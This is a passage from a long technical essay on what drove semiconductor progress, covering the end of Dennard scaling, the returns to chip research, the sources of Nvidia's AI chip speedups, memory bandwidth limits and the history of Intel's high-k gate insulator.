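| Length, width and insulator thickness | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Voltage | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Current | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Delay of a circuit | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Area of a circuit | 1/κ² | 0.51 |
| Power used by a circuit | 1/κ² | 0.51 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1 |

Power is voltage times current, so it falls by κ². The area also falls by κ², so the heat from each square millimetre stays the same. A chipmaker could therefore put twice as many transistors on a chip and run them 40 per cent faster without better cooling. Dennard's group tested the rules by building transistors with κ = 5. After the group rescaled the voltages and currents, the small transistors' electrical behaviour closely matched that of the large ones.

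A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leakage rises exponentially as engineers lower the threshold voltage, which is the voltage at which the transistor turns on. How steeply it rises depends on temperature, and shrinking the transistor does not make the rise less steep, as the 1974 paper already pointed out. In an example from *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005), lowering the threshold by only about 0.16 volts increases leakage a hundredfold. The paper gives a best threshold of about 0.18 volts for a typical transistor of the time, which left little room to lower it further. With the threshold fixed, lowering the supply voltage saves energy but makes the circuit slower.

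Supply voltages therefore fell slowly, if at all, from the 130 nm generation onwards. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) puts the practical minimum at about 1 volt and adds a second limit, that the insulating layer under the gate leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick. If the voltage stays the same while dimensions shrink and circuits speed up by a factor of 1.4, the heat per unit of area doubles in every generation. Even at an unchanged clock speed, it rises by 40 per cent. By about 2005 processors had become too hot for designers to keep raising clock speeds, so they began to put several slower processors, or cores, on each chip.

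Engineers had about thirty years' warning of the leakage problem. TechSpot's *Scaling dead at 130nm says IBM CTO* reports that when it arrived, IBM's chief technology officer, Bernie Meyerson, complained that no mature alternative transistor was available. The industry had escaped an earlier power problem by moving to CMOS, the type of circuit it still uses, but this time it had no successor to move to. That counts against the idea that slow research always produces results in time. Still, transistors kept shrinking and chips kept improving, although clock speed, which had been a main source of better performance, stopped rising.

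### Separating manufacturing from design

The number of transistors on a chip does not determine how much work it does. In *CPU DB* (Danowitz and colleagues, 2012), a Stanford group collected data on 790 processors from 17 manufacturers to find out how much of the gain in processor performance came from manufacturing. The group measured how fast a basic logic gate was in each manufacturing generation, and used this to estimate how an old processor would perform if a modern factory made it. The difference between that estimate and the performance of a real modern processor is the contribution of design and software.

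Danowitz and colleagues found that manufacturing and design contributed almost equally to performance gains. After they removed the effect of faster transistors, performance had still improved a hundredfold since Intel's 80386 processor of 1985. Designers used extra transistors to let chips execute several instructions at once, predict which instructions would come next and store more data on the chip. Some of the gain came from better compilers, the programs that translate software into instructions for the chip. In one extreme case, a benchmark score rose 18-fold on unchanged hardware.

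The same database can be used to repeat Moore's accounting for the 25 years after the 80386. In that time, the area of a transistor shrank by a factor of almost 4,000, the number of transistors on a chip rose by a factor of 16,000, and chips became up to 2.9 times larger. Measured in doublings, smaller transistors supplied about 86 per cent of the growth in number and larger chips about 11 per cent, leaving only 3 per cent for better packing. Cleverness thus no longer added much to the transistor count, although it supplied about half of the gain in performance.

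That half also depended on manufacturing, however. Under Pollack's rule, an old rule of thumb, the performance of a processor design grows with the square root of its complexity. The Stanford data roughly fit this, as each doubling of the number of transistors raised performance by about 30 per cent after adjusting for transistor speed. The designers' hundredfold gain therefore used much of the 16,000-fold increase in transistors that lithography and process development had supplied. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* likewise traces almost all the progress in graphics processors between 2006 and 2021 to smaller transistors and more cores, and extra cores also need extra transistors. If manufacturing had stopped improving in 1985, designers would still have found some improvements, but surely not a hundredfold gain.

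Neither accounting separates materials research from lithography. *Improved Materials Dominate Chip Evolution* (2005) reports a rough division that an IBM executive, Paul Farrar, gave at a conference. He estimated that "scheduled innovation", which included new materials such as strained silicon, supplied more than 60 per cent of the performance gain at the 65 nm generation and nearly as much at 90 nm, with ordinary shrinking supplying the rest. The report of the talk gives no method, and Farrar ran process development at IBM, so the percentages deserve little weight.

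The timing is more reliable, because Intel, a competitor, described the same change. *CMOS is dead … Long live CMOS!* (Mayberry, 2007), a presentation by Intel's director of components research, describes an era of "simple" scaling that lasted about ten years and ended with the 130 nm generation of 2001. From 90 nm onwards, Intel needed new materials as well as smaller dimensions.

| Accounting | Period | What it measures | Sources of the gain |
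|---|---|---|---|
| Moore | 1959–1975 | Components per chip | Cleverness 42%, finer dimensions 31%, larger chips 27% |
| *CPU DB* | 25 years from 1985 | Transistors per chip | Smaller transistors 86%, larger chips 11%, packing 3% |
| *CPU DB* | 25 years from 1985 | Processor performance | Manufacturing about half, design and software about half |
| Farrar, IBM | 90 nm and 65 nm generations | Performance gain | Innovation, including materials, about 60%; shrinking about 40% |

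The percentages in the first two rows come from converting the published factors into doublings. The table only partly supports Forethought's claim about small contributions. Design, which has a short lag, supplied a large share of performance, as the claim requires. But the share from new materials seems to have grown sharply once shrinking transistors alone stopped making them faster.

### The research effort behind the trend

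Steady growth in transistor numbers required more and more research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor numbers, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. To estimate the number of researchers, they added up the research budgets of Intel, Fairchild, Motorola, Texas Instruments, Samsung and more than two dozen other chipmakers and equipment manufacturers, then divided the total by the average income of highly educated workers. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired, although firms spent some of it on laboratories and materials.

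The total covers chip design, process development and equipment research, but does not show how much went to each. It also leaves out universities and public laboratories, where much basic materials science takes place. If their effort grew more slowly than the firms' did, the combined effort rose less than 18-fold.

Bloom and colleagues used a constant growth rate of 35 per cent a year, or a doubling every two years, as their measure of research output. They define research productivity as this growth rate divided by the number of researchers. Since the growth rate held steady while the number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8 per cent a year. They tried several rules for which spending to include, and even the most cautious gave an eightfold fall.

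Putting research into use was also becoming more expensive. According to Moore, a typical production tool cost about $12,000 in 1968, and in 1995 he expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years. The new tools processed about as many wafers an hour as the old ones, but each wafer had 16 times the area, so the equipment cost per unit of area had risen about sixtyfold. Density had increased several thousandfold, which more than made up for this, but Moore suspected that money would eventually control the pace of progress.

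### From research effort to returns

Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21.5 times, while research effort doubled about 4.2 times. Each doubling of effort therefore accompanied about five doublings of transistors, which puts the returns to research, r, far above one. Ideas were still getting harder to find, because constant growth needed more and more researchers. But r matters more for a feedback loop, in which better chips would supply the extra research.

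Davidson and colleagues start from almost the same number, an r of about 5. It comes from an earlier report by Davidson on calculations per dollar, a measure that includes cheaper manufacturing and lower energy use as well as density. They cut r to 3 to count only thinking, which they assume makes up 60 per cent of all research inputs. They then roughly double it, to 6, for the benefit of more capable AI. They reduce it to about 4 because the easiest discoveries come first, and lower it again, by an unstated amount, for physical limits.

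The step from 5 to 3 depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Multiplying by 0.6 is correct if the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 1. Then a hundredfold increase in thinking with the same laboratories raises total research input about 16-fold. With σ = 0.5, even unlimited thinking could not raise it more than 2.5-fold. We can't tell from the historical data which value is right, because firms expanded their research staff and laboratories together.

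The adjustment for easier discoveries is a judgement call. The doubling for more capable AI depends on how training size affects the quality of a model's work. Davidson estimated that this effect adds one to two further doublings for each doubling of training size, and the calculation uses one. The steps are reasonable rough guesses, but two of them rest on evidence from outside the chip industry or on no data.

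### What a slow history reveals about a fast one

A larger problem is that r does not measure lags. Suppose every research result takes ten years to reach a chip, and research effort grows by 6.8 per cent a year. The cumulative research that has reached chips is then always about half of the cumulative research done. Because this ratio is constant, both totals double in the same time. An economist would therefore calculate the same r of about 5 whether the lag was ten days or ten years.

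This makes a great difference when research speeds up suddenly. At a growth rate of 6.8 per cent a year, all past research adds up to about 15 years' work at the current level. Suppose AI did ten years' worth of the thinking in one year. With r = 3, the formula predicts chips almost five times better by the end of that year, compared with about 1.4 times in an ordinary year. With the same r, but a ten-year delay before any results arrived, none of the extra improvement would be in use by then.

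The record also contains no comparable rush. Research effort doubled about once every ten years, roughly as long as a new material takes to get from the laboratory to the factory, so slow stages always had time to respond to one doubling before the next was complete. Because effort grew so steadily over time, the data also can't show how much progress came from adding researchers and how much simply needed more years. Bloom and colleagues expect a sudden expansion to work less well than a gradual one. Doubling research within a year could lead teams to duplicate each other's work, whereas gradual growth gives them time to spread out. To check their results, they also consider a case in which doubling the number of researchers raises useful research only about 1.7-fold.

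The loop could still accelerate despite these problems. If the slow stages contributed nothing new during a compressed schedule, and gains from fast and slow stages multiply, r would fall by the slow stages' share of past doublings. If that share were half, Davidson's r of 4 would become 2, still enough for progress to accelerate. The share would have to exceed three-quarters for r to fall below 1.

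That is a wide margin, but it depends on the fast stages continuing to improve chips at their historical rate while the slow ones stand still. The processor data suggest they wouldn't, because much of the designers' success came from using transistors that manufacturing kept supplying. Without new process nodes, r for chip design would probably start above 1 and then decline as designers ran out of ways to use the transistors they had. How soon that would happen depends on how much a design can improve on a fixed node. History offers little evidence about this, because new nodes kept arriving every two or three years.

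## What made AI chips faster from 2012 onwards

AI chips have improved much faster than process nodes, so they are a better test than ordinary processors of how far design can get ahead of manufacturing. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, compared the company's K20X of 2012 with its H100, which came out about ten years later. The K20X could do at most 3.94 trillion operations a second when running a finished AI model. The H100 can do 4,000 trillion, a thousandfold gain on a single chip.

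### Where the thousandfold gain came from

Dally splits the gain into four factors. The largest, 16×, comes from number formats, meaning how many bits a chip uses for each number. Nvidia built the K20X for graphics, which needs 32 bits, and for scientific computing, which needs 64. AI models ran on it in 32 bits. Neural networks can work with much less precise numbers, so later chips used 16 bits and then 8. A multiplier circuit combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the bits cuts the work to about a quarter, and halving them again cuts it to about a sixteenth.

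The second factor, 12.5×, comes from instructions that each perform more calculations. Before a chip can calculate anything, it must fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers. On the manufacturing process that Dally uses for comparison, these steps take about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while one multiplication and one addition together take 1.5. In 2017 Nvidia introduced an instruction that multiplies two small matrices, doing 128 operations for 110 picojoules plus the same 30 of overhead. The energy per operation fell from almost 16 picojoules to about 1.1. Nvidia calls the circuits that carry out such instructions "tensor cores".

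New process nodes, from 28 nm to 5 nm, made chips 2.5 times faster. The last factor of 2 came from sparsity. Many of the numbers in a neural network are close to zero, and Nvidia's chips since the A100 of 2020 can skip two out of every four if a developer has set those two to exactly zero.

*DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to the B200, which can do 20,000 trillion operations a second, about 5,000 times as many as the K20X. Using 4-bit numbers doubled the speed again, and so did adding a second die (a separate piece of silicon), which Nvidia joins to the first and counts as part of the same chip. Because these gains multiply, the table compares them by their shares of the logarithm of the total gain.

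| Source of the gain | To the H100 | Share | To the B200 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 40% | 32× | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 37% | 12.5× | 30% |
| Process nodes | 2.5× | 13% | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% | 2× | 8% |
| Second die | – | – | 2× | 8% |
| All factors multiplied | 1,000× | | 4,800× | |

Dally repeated the newer figures in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), a talk at the National University of Singapore, and joked that Nvidia had "kind of cheated" with the second die. The second die doubles the silicon each chip needs from a fab, so its contribution comes from more chip production rather than better chip technology. Without it, the gain is about 2,500×. The B200 also uses more electricity, so operations per joule have risen only 1,250-fold.

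Number formats, instructions and sparsity together supplied 87 per cent of the gain up to the H100. All three are part of chip design, which has a short lag, so this looks like strong support for Forethought's claim that slow stages contribute little.

### The transistors that design used

Dally explained in the Singapore talk that the process factor in this accounting measures the gain in performance per watt. It does not, however, count the extra transistors that a new node fits on a chip. The K20X had about 7.1 billion transistors. The H100 has about eleven times as many, at 80 billion according to Wccftech's comparison of recent Nvidia chips. The H100 is close to the largest chip that a lithography machine can print at once, so most of the extra transistors had to come from denser nodes.

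If we measure manufacturing's contribution by transistor count, it is a factor of 11 instead of 2.5, and its share of the thousandfold gain rises from 13 to 35 per cent. Designers needed those transistors for the matrix circuits and the on-chip memory that supplies those circuits with numbers.

Manufacturing accounts for an even larger share of the gain when chips are compared at a fixed number format. According to Nvidia's *Inside the NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform*, the H100's generation can do 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second, 17 times as many as the K20X. It has 11 times as many transistors, which leaves only a factor of 1.5 for better design and faster clocks. An informal estimate from an online forum, which holds the number format and sparsity constant, puts the growth in performance per unit of chip area at about 1.35-fold a year, with about 1.25-fold from transistor density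 and about 1.1-fold from Nvidia's designs. Density would then account for about 70 per cent of the gain. The estimate comes without a calculation, and the 32-bit comparison somewhat understates the designers' contribution, because they deliberately used most of their new transistors for low-precision matrix circuits.

The factors depend on each other, so none of these shares is the true one. Suppose, for illustration, that matrix instructions would have made a 28 nm chip only 3× faster, because it had little room for the circuits, but make a 5 nm chip 12.5× faster. Suppose also that moving an old design to 5 nm makes it 2.5× faster, so that both changes together give about 31×. If we count the new node first, it accounts for 2.5×, or 27 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. If we count the instructions first, they account for 3× and the node for the remaining 10.4×, which raises its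 share to 68 per cent. Logarithms divide the speedup fairly only when each factor would have had the same effect without the others.

Smaller number formats probably depend least on better manufacturing, because they need fewer transistors. Dally's slides give the area of a 32-bit multiplier as 7,700 square micrometres on a 45 nm process, compared with 282 for an 8-bit integer multiplier. Switching to the smaller format therefore lets a designer fit 27 times as many multipliers into the same space without any improvement in manufacturing. That is a bigger gain than the elevenfold increase in the chip's transistor count over ten years.

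### The accelerator wall

Companies have designed special chips, known as accelerators, for AI and several other uses. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, asked how much of these chips' improvement came from their design and how much from better transistors. They used the data sheets of 1,612 processors and 1,001 graphics chips to build a model that predicts how capable a chip should be from its process node, size, clock speed and power limit. They divided the actual improvement between two chips by the improvement the model predicted. The result, which they call the chip specialisation return, is the part of the gain that came from design and software.

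| Use | Total gain in speed | Specialisation return |
|---|---|---|
| Video decoding | 64× | Below 1 for the fastest chips |
| Computer games on graphics chips | 13 to 16× | 1.0 to 1.6× |
| Bitcoin mining | 510× | 1.7× |
| Image recognition with neural networks | 9 to 24× | Up to 6× |

In the first three cases, almost all the improvement came from more and better transistors. Bitcoin mining is the clearest case because the calculation never changes. Miners made one enormous gain by switching from ordinary processors to specialised chips, but nearly all later gains came from newer nodes. The first graphics chips on a new node typically made poorer use of their transistors than the last ones on the old node, and later designs caught up as engineers learned to use the new node.

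Neural networks were the exception. In a post for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, Fuchs and Wentzlaff explained that the field was still young. They expected its returns to flatten too as the best designs became known, because "optimization gains are non-recurring", meaning that each way of fitting a calculation to a chip can be discovered only once.

The same division gives a much higher return for Nvidia's AI chips. They became a thousand times faster with eleven times as many transistors, which leaves a factor of about 90, or somewhat less after allowing for faster clocks. The return is higher largely because AI chips can use less precise number formats, whereas a Bitcoin miner can't save work by rounding because it has to get every bit right.

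Fuchs and Wentzlaff also projected how much further each kind of chip could improve by the 5 nm node, which they wrongly took to be the last. For neural networks, they expected speed to rise by another factor of 2.1 to 3.4. Nvidia's peak figures rose 77-fold from 2018 to the B200. The two aren't directly comparable, because the projection used data from reprogrammable chips running two image-recognition networks from 2012 and 2014, but the gap suggests that extending past trends misses new ideas such as the 4-bit format.

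In a follow-up, *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization* (2026), Yu and Wentzlaff look at the next eight nodes, in which transistors shrink more slowly. They calculate that with current design methods, matching past performance gains would require at least 78 times the chip area by the last of these nodes, at 117 times the manufacturing cost. Each node would need about 1.7 times as much silicon as the one before. Stacking layers of circuits would supply some of the area. Making up the rest would require different designs or far more silicon.

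### Progress without a new node

Nvidia's record shows what designers can do while the node stays the same. Dally's chart gives each chip's peak speed, and the Singapore talk gives its node.

| Step | Node | Gain in peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| K20X to M40 | 28 nm for both | 1.7× |
| M40 to P100 | 28 to 16 nm | 3.1× |
| P100 to Q8000 | 16 nm for both | 12.3× |
| Q8000 to A100 | 16 to 7 nm | 4.8× |
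| A100 to H100 | 7 to 5 nm | 3.2× |
| H100 to B200 | Two versions of one node | 5× |

The three steps without a new node together made chips 107 times faster, and the three with a new node made them 47 times faster. On a logarithmic scale, 55 per cent of the total gain came while the node was essentially unchanged. Leaving out the second die and sparsity halves the gain in each group and hardly alters the split.

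The step from the P100 to the Q8000 is the most relevant to whether slow stages limit AI progress. In about two years, designers made a chip twelve times faster at its peak without a new node. They did it by adding matrix instructions and 8-bit numbers, two changes that were already possible. A feedback loop that regularly produced such changes could make chips much faster before it needed better lithography. However, no other step between chips on the same node brought nearly as large a speedup, and the next largest relied on a second die.

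An article in *Communications of the ACM*, *Defying Moore*, approaches the question from the other side and estimates how much a new node helps if the design stays the same. It divides the running time of an AI program into three parts. The share r_c goes on calculation, r_b on waiting for data from memory, and r_l on delays that neither faster calculation nor faster memory would remove. If a new node speeds these parts up by factors s_c, s_b and s_l, the whole program speeds up by

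1 / (r_b/s_b + r_c/s_c + r_l/s_l)

which is Amdahl's law with three parts. For language models the article uses r_c = 0.64 and r_l = 0.10, leaving 0.26 for r_b. Moving from 12 nm to 3 nm fits 6.7 times as many calculating circuits into the same area and makes them about 2.2 times faster, so s_c is 14.5. Delays improve more slowly, by roughly the square root of 6.7, or 2.6. The article assumes that a new node does nothing for the speed of memory, so s_b is 1. The program as a whole then runs

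1 / (0.26 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6) = 2.9

times faster. Three generations of doubling would have suggested eight times. From 7 nm to 3 nm the gain is only 1.45×.

The researchers checked the formula by predicting how much faster six AI programs would run on Nvidia's A100 than on its predecessor, the V100. For a language model, it predicted 2.3× and they measured 2.1×. It overestimated the speedup for five of the six programs, most of all for one that recommends products, where it predicted 1.8× and they measured 1.2×. So 2.9× may, if anything, be too high.

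They also designed a 12 nm AI chip, Galileo, and simulated it against Nvidia's newer ones. A version with about the same peak speed as the 7 nm A100 trained models 2.2 times as fast on average, using less than two-thirds of the area, because it kept its circuits busier and moved less data. Against the 5 nm H100, the largest version that a factory could print was only 1.1 times as fast in training, and it was slower on a language model because the H100 could switch to 8-bit numbers. Galileo exists only in simulation, and a real chip would also need years of work on its software to match Nvidia's. The result still suggests that a good design can make up for being one or two nodes behind, though this becomes harder as the competing chip gets more transistors.

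### From the H100 to Rubin

The table gives a more recent comparison, using Nvidia's latest chip generations, and separates the effects of the node, the amount of silicon and the number format. It counts only the operations that the chip performs, not the multiplications by zero that it skips. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.

| | H100 | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
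| TSMC process | 4N | 4NP | 3 nm |
| Dies | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Transistors | 80 billion | 208 billion | 336 billion |
| Maximum power | 700 W | 1,200 W | About 1,800 to 2,300 W |
| 8-bit speed | 2 petaflops | 5 petaflops | 17.5 petaflops |
| 4-bit speed | – | 10 petaflops | 35 petaflops |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 22 TB/s |

The first two columns come from Wccftech. For Rubin, the process comes from Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* and the speeds from its *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*. The power figure is the least certain because it comes from *Nvidia Vera Rubin*, a community page on AgentWiki.

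The manufacturing process hardly changed from the H100 to Blackwell. The 8-bit speed rose 2.5-fold and the number of transistors 2.6-fold, so 8-bit speed per transistor did not increase. Nvidia advertised a larger gain because of Blackwell's new 4-bit format. Its presentation at Hot Chips (2024), a conference for chip designers, shows that each processing block does twice as many operations per clock tick in 4 bits as in 8.

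Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell at 4-bit calculation, although it uses the same format and the same number of dies. The new node supplied 1.6 times as many transistors, which leaves a factor of 2.2 for design, clock speed and power. Most of this probably comes from the tensor cores, which do twice as much work per clock tick as Blackwell's, according to Nvidia's *Inside NVIDIA Rubin GPU Architecture*. Rubin also draws between 1.5 and 1.9 times as much power, so it does roughly twice as much calculation per watt. Nvidia's *Inside NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* shows that an intermediate chip, Blackwell Ultra, had already reached 15 petaflops in 4 bits without a new node or more transistors. Its designers gave 4-bit calculation a larger share of the chip and let the chip draw more power.

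Speed in the best available format rose 17.5-fold over the two generations from the H100 to Rubin. A second die gave 2×, denser transistors 2.1×, the 4-bit format 2×, and everything else, including higher power, about 2.1×. On a logarithmic scale, each accounts for about a quarter of the gain. Density, which depends on the slow stages, therefore contributed about as much as the new format. The second die and higher power, which are not improvements in chip technology, together also supplied a good part of the gain.

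### Which gains can recur

Smaller number formats, the largest factor in Dally's accounting, also have the clearest limit. They have gone from 32 bits to 4, and only two more halvings would bring them to a single bit. Even 4 bits took some ingenuity, because they allow only 16 different values. Nvidia gives every group of 16 numbers its own scale, so that the available values cover only that group's range. It also clips the few extreme numbers, which makes the rest more precise. Dally calculates that with the best clipping, 4 bits are almost as accurate as 6.

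Rubin can already store weights (the numbers a model learns in training) in fewer than 4 bits. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) describes a mode in which the chip stores each weight as a 3-bit index into a table of eight values. The chip looks up the value and multiplies in 8 bits, so the mode saves memory but not arithmetic. In the Singapore talk, Dally said that the step from 32 to 16 bits was really easy and that the step below 4 will be harder, but that there is "still room for a bunch of doublings". Some coding methods use less than one bit per number on average, but it is unclear how much arithmetic they would save.

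Complex instructions produced a 12.5-fold gain, but they can add very little to it. Fetching and decoding once took twenty times as much energy as the arithmetic. By Dally's figures the overhead is now about 11 per cent, so removing it entirely would improve efficiency by little more than a tenth.

The factor of two that Nvidia has counted for sparsity since 2020 was partly theoretical. To use sparsity, developers had to remove half of a model's weights and retrain the model, and Ibarra and colleagues write that "nobody used it". Without sparsity, the thousandfold gain was about five-hundredfold in practice. Rubin can instead drop small values while the model is running, with no retraining. In benchmark results that Nvidia presented at a 2026 conference, accuracy stayed close to that of the full calculation, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).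 If developers adopt this method, they will get the gain from sparsity in practice.

Dally estimated in 2024 that better number formats, sparsity and data movement could together make hardware about ten times more efficient. A small Nvidia research chip, made on a 5 nm process, gives this estimate some support. It performed 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with about 9 trillion for the H100. However, it did so at a very low voltage, using 4-bit numbers, half of them zeros, and it lacked most of what a full processor needs, so a product would be less efficient.

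A tenfold gain is a little more than three doublings. If AI systems could do the design work in months, they might achieve these doublings quickly, and the loop would speed up for a while without any new materials or machines. After that, designers would need either more transistors or a new idea as good as small number formats. New process nodes are the only source of gains in Dally's accounting that has recurred every few years, and he expects less from each new one. But nobody predicted in 2012 that 4-bit arithmetic would work for large models, so designers can probably find more gains than the ideas now in view suggest.

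### Memory bandwidth

Memory has clearly limited the speed of AI chips. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every weight it uses from memory. When the chip is serving a single user, it needs each weight for only one multiplication and one addition, so its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. Its speed then depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver per second.

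Suppose a model has to read 50 gigabytes of weights for each token. An H100, which can read 3.35 terabytes a second from memory, can produce at most 67 tokens a second for one user, and Rubin at most 440. Doubling the number of tensor cores would raise neither limit, because memory and arithmetic are strong complements when a model is generating tokens.

Developers get around the problem by serving many users at once, so the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. An H100 working in 8 bits needs about 300 users to keep its arithmetic units busy. Rubin, working in 4 bits, needs about 400. Serving many users at once helps lower the cost per token, but the chip must also read a separate store of earlier text for each user, and no user gets an answer faster. The delay most affects AI agents that work through many steps in sequence.

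In the four years from the H100 to Rubin, memory bandwidth grew 6.6-fold, or about 1.6-fold a year. Arithmetic speed in the best available format grew 17.5-fold, roughly doubling every year, so the ratio of arithmetic speed to bandwidth rose 2.7-fold. Smaller number formats offset most of that increase, because a 4-bit weight takes half as long to read as an 8-bit one. If formats stop shrinking, designers will lose a way to speed up both arithmetic and the reading of weights.

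The formula in *Defying Moore* shows how much memory speed limits the benefit of newer chip processes. Moving from 12 nm to 3 nm gives a 2.9× benefit, and even infinitely fast calculation would raise that only to about 3.3× if memory speed stayed the same. If memory bandwidth tripled as well, the benefit would be 5.9×.

Memory bandwidth nearly tripled from Blackwell to Rubin. The new memory, HBM4, has twice as many connections to the processor as the previous type, and Nvidia and the memory makers also made each connection faster. Early tests by the cloud company CoreWeave suggest that the extra bandwidth helped most where memory had been the main limit. Ibarra and colleagues compared the results with their own measurements of Blackwell Ultra. When each user received up to 100 tokens a second, Rubin produced about twice as many tokens for the same electricity. At 200 tokens a second, where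 each chip serves fewer users at once, it produced about four times as many. Faster links between the chips account for part of the difference. Chipmakers thus sped up the slow component within one generation, although they still have to make enough of the new memory.

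## Materials research: how long it takes and what it adds

Dally's accounting puts everything that manufacturing contributed to AI chips into one factor, the process node. A new node combines finer printing with new materials. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill called materials science a smaller driver of progress than chip design or lithography, but they meant only the science behind the materials. To judge that claim, we have to separate two kinds of work. Researchers first discover a material by making a sample and measuring its properties. Engineers then build it into a process, making sure it survives hundreds of manufacturing steps and behaves the same way in billions of transistors. These two stages were decades apart in the best-documented case, a new insulator that Intel brought to market in 2007.

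### An insulator five atoms thick

A thin insulator stops current from flowing between a transistor's gate and its channel. The gate and the channel together form a capacitor, whose capacitance per unit of area is

C = k · ε₀ / t

Here t is the thickness of the insulator, ε₀ is a physical constant, and k, the dielectric constant, measures how strongly the charges inside the material respond to an electric field. More capacitance means more charge in the channel, so more current flows when the transistor is on. The traditional insulator, silicon dioxide, has a k of only 3.9, so engineers raised the capacitance by making the layer thinner. *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007) reports that it shrank from about 100 nanometres to 1.2, or about five atoms.

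Electrons can tunnel through such a thin layer. Each electron has a small probability of appearing on the far side even though it lacks the energy to cross, and this probability rises steeply as the layer gets thinner. Intel's engineers first saw the leak in chips made in 2001, and two years later it was about 100 times as large. They stopped thinning the layer at the 90 nm generation and kept it at 1.2 nanometres for the next one. Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium-based transistors* (2008) puts the leakage at about 100 amperes per square centimetre for a layer approaching 1 nanometre, which wastes power and overheats the chip.

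The formula suggests a solution. If k is larger, the layer can be thicker without losing capacitance. Engineers compare insulators by their equivalent oxide thickness (EOT), the thickness of silicon dioxide that would give the same capacitance:

EOT = t · 3.9 / k

With a dielectric constant (k) of 22, a 6.8-nanometre film of hafnium oxide has the same capacitance as 1.2 nanometres of silicon dioxide. A 3-nanometre film is two and a half times as thick as the old silicon dioxide layer but has an equivalent oxide thickness (EOT) of only about half a nanometre.

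Many oxides have a high k, but few can withstand the rest of manufacturing. In the usual process, engineers heat the wafer to around 1,000 °C after building the gate. *Materials and Processes for High k Gate Stacks* (Osburn, Campbell and colleagues, 2006) describes what this did to some of the candidates. Ten seconds at 1,000 °C raised the EOT of a lanthanum oxide layer from an excellent 0.62 nanometres to 1.12, apparently because oxygen passed through the film and grew silicon dioxide underneath. Metal atoms from lanthanum aluminate moved into the silicon. Hafnium oxide and its relatives performed best overall, although they too needed a thin layer of silicon dioxide below them. That layer adds about 0.3 nanometres to the EOT, which cancels much of the benefit once the target falls below 0.7.

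### From a known oxide to a working transistor

Researchers were already studying hafnium oxide in the 1970s. Balog, Schieber and colleagues deposited films of it on silicon and found that their electrical behaviour was good and stable (*Thin films of metal oxides on silicon by chemical vapor deposition*, 1972). The same group later measured a dielectric constant (k) of 22 to 25 (*Chemical vapor deposition and characterization of HfO2 films from organo-hafnium compounds*, 1977). According to Osburn and Huff, in *MOSFET Device Scaling*, some of the pioneers of the field-effect transistor had used barium and strontium titanate in the 1950s because of their high dielectric constants. But silicon dioxide worked extremely well, and chipmakers had no reason to replace it until they could see that it was approaching its limit.

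Intel began looking for a replacement for silicon dioxide in about 1996. After an industry roadmap drew attention to the problem in 1997, two research consortia paid for a centre where researchers from 14 universities evaluated hundreds of combinations of insulator and gate. In *Ultrathin hafnium oxide with low leakage and excellent reliability* (1999), Lee, Kang and colleagues then reported making a hafnium oxide film with an equivalent oxide thickness of 1.15 nanometres. It leaked 0.03 amperes per square centimetre, thousands of times less than silicon dioxide at about 1 nanometre. They described their work as the first study of ultrathin hafnium oxide as a gate insulator. It came 27 years after hafnium oxide films were first made on silicon.

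For the first two years, every oxide that Intel tried trapped charge, so a test capacitor behaved differently each time the engineers charged it. The trapping occurred because the method of making the films left tiny gaps and pockets in them. Atomic layer deposition, a newer technique that builds up a film one layer of atoms at a time, solved this problem for hafnium and zirconium oxides.

The first transistors made with these films performed worse than the old ones. They needed too much voltage to turn on, and charge moved through them slowly. Intel's researchers used experiments and computer simulations to trace both faults to how the oxide interacted with the silicon gate. The charges that give the oxide its high k also vibrate, which knocks electrons in the channel off course. A metal gate holds hundreds of times as many electrons as a silicon one, enough to screen the channel from the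 vibrations, and it bonds better with the oxide.

That set off a search for two metals, one for each electrical type of transistor. Few candidates had the right properties and could also withstand the heat, so Intel added the metal after the hottest step, which many competitors thought was too big a change from the usual process. Intel made its first satisfactory transistors in mid-2003, committed to using them in its next generation of processors in late 2004, had a working memory chip with more than a billion transistors in January 2006, and launched the first product in November 2007.

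Research at Intel had taken about seven years and development another four. Compared with the previous generation, the new transistors passed 25 per cent more current at the same leakage between their two ends, or leaked less than a fifth as much at the same current. Part of this improvement may come from other changes between the generations. The engineers reported that leakage through the insulator fell more than tenfold, while Intel's *High-k and Metal Gate Transistor Research* gives a reduction of more than 25-fold for one type of transistor and more than 1,000-fold for the other. The change added about 3 per cent to the cost of a wafer.

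### Copper, strained silicon and resists

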